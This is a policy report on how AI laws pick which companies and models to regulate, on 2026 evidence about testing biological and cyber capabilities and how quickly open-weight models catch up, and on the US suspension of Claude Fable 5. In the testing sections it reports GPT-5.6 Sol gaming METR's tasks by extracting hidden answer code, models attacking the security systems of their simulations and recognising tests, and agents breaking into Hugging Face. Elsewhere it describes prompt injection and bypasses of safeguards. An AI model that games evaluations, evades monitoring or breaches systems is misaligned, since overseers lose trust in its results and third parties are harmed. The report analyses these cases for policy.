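Suppose 100 hospitals use 100 different AI systems to order medicines, and each system fails independently on 1 percent of days. On an average day, one system fails, and that hospital can borrow medicines from its neighbours. If all 100 hospitals use the same model, and it fails on 1 percent of days, the average number of failures stays the same, but every hospital is affected on the same three or four days a year and none can borrow from the others.

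*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, compares the risks of a widely used AI system to those of a large bank. Ball later joined the White House science office and now works at OpenAI. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent reads a web page and obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden there. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on the same agent, one such trick could make systems fail throughout the economy, even if the model could never help anyone make a weapon. A capability threshold for weapons or hacking would miss this danger.

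Large companies can also afford stricter rules more easily. A $2 million audit costs 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 40 percent for one that earns $5 million. Regulators have few technical experts, so they also benefit from concentrating on the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan count at the frontier.

However, wider use multiplies a product's benefits as well as its faults, and people notice a common fault sooner in a popular product. Stricter rules may also burden smaller companies. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, written on behalf of start-ups, argues that rules for the biggest models also affect the small firms that build on them.

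### How the laws measure size

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for deciding whether a model below the compute threshold belongs in the category with the heaviest duties. As *Legal Considerations* explains, they include the number of parameters, the training data and benchmark results. Two concern users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. It also considers the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no figure.

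A popular product will easily reach more than 10,000 businesses, but that settles only one of the seven criteria. The annex counts registered users, so it may understate the reach of an open-weight model, which people can use without registering.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a much higher user threshold for online platforms and search engines. Those averaging at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess their risks every year, pay for an independent audit and give vetted researchers access to data. A chat assistant comes under these rules only if it works as a platform or search engine, because the law was not written for AI models.

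California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use training compute and revenue as thresholds, not the number of users. Broadly, they apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and they place more extensive duties on those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions as nearly identical.

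A bill in Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to be able to shut down their largest AI systems. It covers a system if developing it took more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the session ended in January.

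| Law or bill | What it covers | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | A model that the Commission designates after weighing seven criteria, including 10,000 registered business users and the number of registered end users | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| EU Digital Services Act | A platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Assess risks yearly, pay for audits, share data with researchers |
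| California SB 53 | A developer with a model above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same | Nearly the same, from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly the same | Nearly the same, plus independent audits from 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A system above $100 million in computing that the company offers to others, with at least $500 million in revenue from it | Keep the ability to shut it down, report incidents within 15 days, obey emergency orders |

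Revenue shows what a company can pay but not how far a fault could spread, which is better measured by the number of users. A free assistant may have 100 million users and little income, while another company may earn $500 million from a few banks. The revenue conditions also differ in what they count. California counts everything a company earns, so a retailer that trained one enormous model for its warehouses would be a large developer. The federal bill would not cover the retailer because it counts only revenue from the AI system itself.

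*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Rishi Bommasani, Scott Singer and colleagues wrote after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, describes thresholds based on a model's observed impact, such as its number of commercial users, as promising for safety policy. It also identifies practical problems, one of which is that developers publish very little about how people use their models. A 2024 index of 14 developers gave them an average of 15 percent for openness about downstream impact, their lowest average for any area.

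Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the companies that distribute models could publish periodic counts of downloads, queries or users. These counts would include open-weight models, whose developers often cannot tell how many people run them. The figures would still be rough, because one person may download a model five times and another may use a single copy to serve a million customers.

### Regulating the developer

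Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover companies instead of particular models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

The idea comes from American financial law. A medicine that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous if its maker gets careless, so regulators can approve medicines one at a time. A bank's safe product can quickly become risky if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An open-weight model is more like the medicine, while a hosted model is more like the bank's product because its safety depends on what the developer does every day.

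Supervising the company also covers dangers that a rule about single models would miss. A foreign government might steal the method used to build a powerful model without stealing the model itself. Or a company might own a highly capable agent that has no secret information about pathogens and a weaker model that has some. The danger might arise only when someone combines the two.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would require covered developers to report at regular intervals on major new abilities and dangerous tendencies they have found in any system they are training, storing or supplying. Regulators would also not have to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, adjust and combine their systems, so a duty to report on each new model would lead to the same disputes about versions and families as a common-use test.

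They also point out that if rules apply only once a model shows a dangerous ability, a developer can avoid them by not looking for such abilities. This objection is serious as long as the public relies on developers for most of what it knows about their models. A condition based on spending applies whatever the developer finds, so it gives the developer no reason to avoid looking.

A company might try to escape the rules by dividing its research among subsidiaries, none of which spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators and courts already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. The California report expresses more doubt about thresholds based on general features of a developer. A threshold based on number of employees would cover a car maker that does a little AI research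 and miss a laboratory with 50 people and an extraordinary model. One based on AI spending would exclude the car maker but could still miss the laboratory.

### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

Rules based on customer numbers miss models that only their developers use. The AI Kill Switch Act would miss them too, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Lieu and Moran introduced the Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, yet Broadband Breakfast asks whether the Act would cover such an incident. The department could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's computers, but a court might disagree.

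The revenue condition could exempt even models on general sale. If each version counts as a separate system, a model launched in June has no revenue from the previous calendar year, so the bill cannot cover it until January. By then its developer may be about to replace it. The Department of Homeland Security could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

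The state laws handle internal models better because their criteria apply to the company. OpenAI counts as a large developer in California whether or not it releases a particular model, and SB 53 requires such developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing has no revenue, so it escapes the fuller duties however dangerous its models are. A research-spending condition would cover that laboratory if it spent enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan also count planned spending, so the condition could apply before the model existed.

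### A capable model from a small firm

Suppose a firm with 30 employees and $20 million in revenue adapts an open-weight model until it can break into most hospital networks, and sells it to 500 customers. The firm would fall far below the revenue thresholds in the three states and in Congress, and below a $1 billion spending threshold. The European test might apply, since the Commission can weigh capabilities along with user numbers, but only if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

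Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their proposal may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They think the leading developers would still need supervision, because their models would create new dangers first. They admit they have no very good answer for the other models. Strict rules on who may possess a capable model would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without cooperation between governments. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

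A law could cover a developer if it is large or if its model has a named dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan say in a note that a condition based on abilities might be reasonable for clearly dangerous ones, but they would treat it with caution because people disagree about how to recognise them. If the law covered a small firm that could not afford a $2 million audit, a government could run the tests itself or pay for them. Exempting the firm's model because the firm is poor would be a mistake, since an attack would do hospitals the same damage whatever the firm's revenue.

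### Reports, audits and limits on access

None of the laws in the table takes a product off the market merely because it is popular or its maker is large. California and New York mainly require companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Illinois also requires independent audits, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the other two states do not.

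Some people who are usually wary of regulation also support this approach. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policies. Lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Developers' reports help with this problem only if somebody can verify them, which is a good argument for the Illinois audits.

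Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) records that the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying frontier models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that Governor Hochul signed the act with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which has no such prohibition. Even in the stricter version, which covered developers based on their size, whether a developer could release a model depended on how dangerous the model was.

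The EU AI Act and the Kill Switch Act both require more than wide use or large size before a model can be restricted. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model only where that is necessary and appropriate. Under the Kill Switch Act, the responsible US department could order a shutdown only after an incident, such as unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. This is sensible, because having many users increases the harm a fault could do but is not evidence of a fault.

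Shutting down a widely used system can itself be dangerous. The bill directs the department to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and it lists milder options, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. These options matter because a company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day, and asking the department to reconsider would not suspend the order.

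Wide use could justify one kind of limit without any evidence that a model is dangerous. EU banks generally may not lend more than a quarter of their core capital to a single client, even a financially sound one, because the bank might not survive if the client failed. A regulator could likewise limit the share of hospitals that depend on one model. If the 100 hospitals in the earlier example were divided between two models that failed independently, all 100 would fail together about once in 27 years instead of three or four times a year. The gain would be smaller if the models shared a weakness, which may happen when models are trained on similar data. Some hospitals would also have to use the worse of the two models.

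## What the evidence shows about measuring danger and about its spread

Whether any of these rules would work depends partly on whether tests can detect a danger before release and how soon people can download a model equivalent to a hosted one. Every capability threshold assumes the tests work, and any limit on a hosted model prevents much less harm once people can download an equivalent. Researchers published better evidence on both questions in 2026 than they had before.

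Some test results suggest that a threshold is too low and covers models that add little danger, while others suggest that it is too high and misses dangerous models. Some tests are too unreliable to show either.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The tests behind the companies' biological thresholds mostly measure what people or models can write down. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work itself.

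The trial ran for eight weeks from June 26, 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main laboratory methods. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than what their public versions would allow.

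Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a person completed three tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The assessors did not know which group had made the samples.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent, though chance could explain that difference. They also got further through the work, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95 percent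 interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and novices could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A threshold based on written biology tests therefore probably overstates how much these models helped novices.

However, so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had assumed when planning the trial that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had expected 12 and 27 percent.

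Participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from August 7. As a precaution, the models' developers had treated both as past a biological threshold, so the trial is some evidence that those precautions came too early. It can't establish this, because the interval around its result includes a doubling, the level Anthropic had set as a warning sign in its test of written protocols. The trial also didn't cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. It didn't test experts, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes, and the models it used are now more than a year old.

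The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, was one of two funders with a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, which left them little room to select a favourable result.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

Tests of cyberattacks can be more realistic, because a simulated network runs on the same kinds of software as a real one. Anterola and colleagues' proposed threshold uses The Last Ones, a simulated network of about 20 machines that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps.

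In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It also solved 73 percent of a separate set of expert-level hacking problems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that, a month later, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

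With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and six successes with a rate of about 26 to 88 percent. The newer version may therefore have been no better at The Last Ones, although its success on the second network suggests that it did improve.

AISI's test networks have no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model could pass the test and still fail against a company that watches its systems, so a threshold based on this test may be too low. But models have also succeeded outside simulations. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company in July, and Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on real software by giving it recent security fixes and asking it to attack computers that had not installed them. The model built working attacks from 8 of 18 fixes for the Firefox browser. It was also given 21 fixes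 for the core of Windows and built 8 attacks that took full control of a computer. Building an attack from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, since the fix shows where to look.

Other evidence suggests that such a threshold may be too high. Lyptus Research tested how long a hacking task models could complete, measured by the time a human would need. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's result rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the researchers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million. An attacker willing to let a model run longer can therefore get more out of it than a test with a low token limit would show.

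Further training can also make an earlier test result obsolete. KrASIA reports that the Chinese company Z.ai raised its model's score on a test of the ability to build attacks from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, without changing the base model. These are the company's own figures. If they are right, someone who downloads an open-weight model might be able to train it past a threshold it did not reach on release.

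Rapid progress makes it hard to set a fixed capability threshold in advance. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber ability was doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. A regulator planning a year ahead would have expected ability to grow 2.8-fold by the first estimate and 5.9-fold by the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

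### Three readings for one model

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks in June 2026 and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating.

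| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is over five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether the model can do honest software work. But a model that breaks into the test to find the answers has also demonstrated a skill that matters for cyberattacks, which a score of zero doesn't reflect.

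METR still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated Sol below even the High level for self-improvement, but treated it as High in cybersecurity and biology. Both conclusions about self-improvement may well be correct, but METR's own measurement could not confirm either, so a threshold based on time horizons would have been unreliable for this model.

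OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

### Models that recognise tests

A test of a model's behaviour is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI found that models can recognise tests. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated, and they were less likely to act deceptively in those cases. METR also saw Sol reasoning about its test environment.

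Good behaviour in simulations is hard to interpret. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the surrounding security systems, but GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved or better at recognising a simulation. METR made a similar point before Astra's release. It was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported Sol's misbehaviour, but said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

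If a model recognises that it is being tested, this is a bigger problem for measuring its behaviour than for measuring its ability. A model that completes a 32-step attack can do so whether or not it knows that the network is a simulation. Failing to complete the attack is less informative, because the model could have failed on purpose. When recognition does distort a result, it usually makes the model look safer than it is, so a result that suggests a model is safe is weaker evidence than one that suggests it is dangerous.

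### How far open-weight models trail

How long a restriction stays useful depends on how soon someone publishes the weights of a model with the same ability, which even a perfect test would not show. The table collects estimates from 2026.

| Source | Date of estimate | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
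| CAISI | July | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber ability of two open models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Model scores | 93 days for the closer of two models |

From January 1 to May 28, the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This method favors the open model, which only has to score within the margin of error. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Its earlier estimate, for January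 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. Developers of closed models also do not always release their best models, so the comparison can miss them. The second reason matters a great deal to a government that wants to know how long a restriction can last, because restricted models are the ones most likely to be missing.

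The British and American governments' testers got similar results for cyberattacks. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber ability, but found its general ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

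AISI warned that its tests cover only cyber ability and support no conclusions about other abilities. Open models' four-month lag in hacking is therefore no evidence of a four-month lag in biology. AISI also said the figure was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the next large open model, Kimi K3, on July 16. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent leading models. Yet TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack, about 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its attempts reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Under the threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed, where even one success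 counts, Kimi K3 had roughly caught up with Mythos, though it still succeeded less reliably.

GLM-5.3 followed in August with an equally uneven record. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws but trailed both in turning flaws into attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 16 estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind in overall cyber ability.

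The latest figures are inconsistent about where the gap is heading. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) suggested that it could grow to nine months. The United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American developers had become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. These are good reasons to expect a longer lag, but the nine-month figure is a guess. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. For cyber ability, four to seven months is a fair summary, with no clear trend. No comparable estimate for biology appears to exist.

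### What the same ability costs later

An ability spreads further when it becomes cheaper to use. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Later open model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2, four months later | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, five months later | $0.28 |

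Someone with $1,000 could run 80 such tasks on Opus 4.5 or more than 3,500 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. The comparison probably makes the cheaper models look better than they are, because it leaves out tasks that they solve only some of the time. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not among the leaders. The figures are advertised prices, and two pairs of models are too few to show a long-term trend. Prices continued to fall in October, when PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reported new cuts by DeepSeek and by MiniMax, which claimed a 70 percent reduction.

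Lower prices also affect what a test should measure. GPT-5.3-Codex could handle much longer tasks when it used five times as many tokens. If the price per token drops to a fifth, an attacker can buy five times as many tokens for the same money. A threshold based on tests with a fixed token limit becomes too high as prices fall, unless the testers raise the limit.

Epoch AI found a more direct example in October. Developers often publish the code of a security fix days before users receive the update. The open model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had reported a similar ability in Mythos Preview. The two tests differ too much to show that GLM-5.3 was as good, but part of the ability had clearly spread within seven months of Mythos's announcement.

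Hardware slows the spread somewhat. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the leading models within a year, but a criminal who can rent a powerful computer doesn't have to wait that long.

### What a short lag means for each position

A short lag weakens the case for a permanent ban on a hosted model. Suppose that a ban prevents $3 billion of harm a month and costs users $1 billion a month, and that an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months. If everyone who would misuse the hosted model switches to the open one, a ban of *T* months, for any *T* of six or more, is worth

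$3 billion × 6 − $1 billion × *T*

A six-month ban is worth $12 billion, an 18-month ban is worth nothing, and a longer one does more harm than good. In practice some criminals will lack the skill or hardware to switch, so the ban keeps a little of its value after the sixth month. A government could also try to stop the open release, but it has little power over a developer in another country.

The same figures support a brief delay if defenders use it. Some defenders can work quickly. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Four months is enough to fix many bugs at that rate, but it is a short time for a hospital that depends on old equipment or a volunteer who maintains software alone. Epoch AI's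 result also means that a delay should last until users have installed the most important fixes.

Even Z.ai, which develops open models, held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to strengthen the model's safeguards, while giving selected security partners controlled access. Two weeks is long enough to repair a few urgent flaws, but too short to prepare an economy.

A marginal-risk rule, which restricts a model only for the danger it adds to what is already available, should lift the restriction when an equivalent open model appears. But the newest closed models still have a lead. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its open competitor. The rule would therefore keep lifting restrictions on older models and imposing them on new ones for as long as closed developers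 stay ahead.

A dangerous ability stays dangerous after it spreads, as supporters of capability thresholds can argue. But once it has spread, the threshold matters mainly for open-weight models not yet published.

These figures measure when someone could first download a model, not how many people use it lawfully, so they don't show that an ability is in common use. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. That is a lawful use of a model with hacking skills, but one company's use in an emergency does not make those skills common. Six months after a closed model first shows an ability, the ability may be so easy to get elsewhere that banning that model would not help much, yet still too rarely used for a common-use test to protect it.

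### Results that should change minds

Another laboratory trial would help most, because biology has the greatest possible harm and the weakest evidence. Nobody appears to have published one with 2026 models. It would have to be much larger than the earlier trial. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, it would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. If a quarter of the novices with AI finished the sequence and the group without AI did no better than before, people who consider biological thresholds alarmist should change their minds. If the whole interval for AI's effect lay below 1.5, people who support the current thresholds should accept higher ones for novices, though perhaps not for experts.

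For cyberattacks, AISI or someone else could add active defenders to the simulated networks and test each model at several token limits. If the models that now complete the attack mostly failed, a threshold based on the undefended network would be too low. If they still succeeded, the main objection to these tests would be much weaker.

To learn whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, researchers could compare how often it misbehaves in tests with how often it does so in real work. If the two rates were about the same, test results would deserve more trust than they do now. METR says that checking whether models are merely learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests do not provide.

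The most useful figure for how fast dangerous abilities spread would be the time from a developer's first internal measurement of an ability to the release of an open-weight model that has it just as reliably. Most current estimates start from the closed model's public release, so they miss the months when only the developer has the ability. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack within about 100 days of Mythos's announcement, but the newer Mythos completed it in most of its attempts. A long restriction would be much easier to defend if open models needed two years to become that reliable. If they needed only six months, even careful vetting could do little more than give defenders a head start.

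## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the tests now proposed in Congress

In June 2026 the US government made an American company withdraw a model that was already on sale. Congress had written no rules for such a case. Members have since proposed several, which differ mainly in what officials would have to prove, and to whom, in future cases.

### From the executive order to the suspension

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after dropping an earlier draft. Lawfare calls that draft about as mild as a serious government response could be, and quotes a source who said Trump "just hates regulation".

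The signed order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave officials until August 1 to produce a voluntary framework and the classified benchmark, a set of tests for deciding which models are "covered". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help choose those partners. The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so being able to help someone make a pathogen would not make a model covered.

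The order imposed no duty on developers. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that it could not lawfully have imposed one, because a compulsory permit would need authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress, and the order invoked no such statute. Ten days later the administration turned to export-control law.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and supplied Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. The government's directive named only these two models, not Claude Mythos Preview, a separate model that Anthropic held back in April. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

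According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the government acted after reports that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. On June 12 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m., gave no specific details of the security concern, and applied even to the company's foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

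The directive restricted access by nationality, which was a poor measure of the danger. Read literally, it barred a hospital in Britain from using the model but let an American criminal continue. Transformer infers that officials wanted the model withdrawn entirely and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. The Atlantic Council objects that export controls normally target a defined end use, such as developing a weapon, whereas this one suspended a whole service for a class of people.

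### Anthropic's reply and the terms of return

Anthropic obeyed the directive but disputed the reasons for it. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. In that report, someone had used the bypass to find a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass. The Atlantic Council reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

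The company also distinguished a narrow bypass from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. Before the launch, testers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal bypass. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to trace attacks. It said that every safeguard in the industry has narrow gaps, and that a rule recalling models over such gaps would therefore stop nearly all launches.

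That is a good argument against recalling models for any bypass, but it doesn't settle this case. The same gap in safeguards may let users do more with a very capable model than with a weaker one, and a demonstration shows only the minimum that a bypass can do. The main evidence that this bypass led no further than what was demonstrated is Anthropic's own review. Outsiders haven't seen the full review or whatever information the government had.

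One official gave Axios a different kind of reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might happen within weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that more than 100 American institutions got Mythos 5 back first. The public regained Fable 5 on July 1. It had been offline for 18 days according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) and 19 according to the Atlantic Council, depending on whether part of a day is counted.

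Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in the letter that lifted the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. As written, that restriction excluded the foreign suppliers of power, water and healthcare that Anthropic had invited to use its restricted models ten days before the suspension.

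### How each criterion decides the case

Enough facts are public to apply the criteria, but each result depends on information that only the company or the government has.

| Ground for restricting | Fable 5, for the public | Mythos 5, for vetted partners |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Allow while the safeguards hold; suspend if a bypass opens the full ability | Keep to vetted users |
| Common use | Protect from a ban, if three days of users count | No protection |
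| Danger added to existing tools | Allow if the bypass gives only what other tools give | Restrict until attackers can get the same help elsewhere |
| Newness | Hold for a stated time while defenders prepare | Let defenders keep it |

Of the three criteria, officials cited capability most clearly, but for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rather than Fable. Two weeks after the Fable directive, the government began approving access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff. Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes an Axios source saying that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that this was what happened "with models of that caliber". If the explanation is true, officials applied the same standard to two companies, which is some evidence against the suspicion that they only wanted to hurt Anthropic,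 which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in March. Mowshowitz guessed, however, that GPT-5.6 would be good but not very like Mythos. People outside the government could not check, because they did not know what score counted as "Mythos-like".

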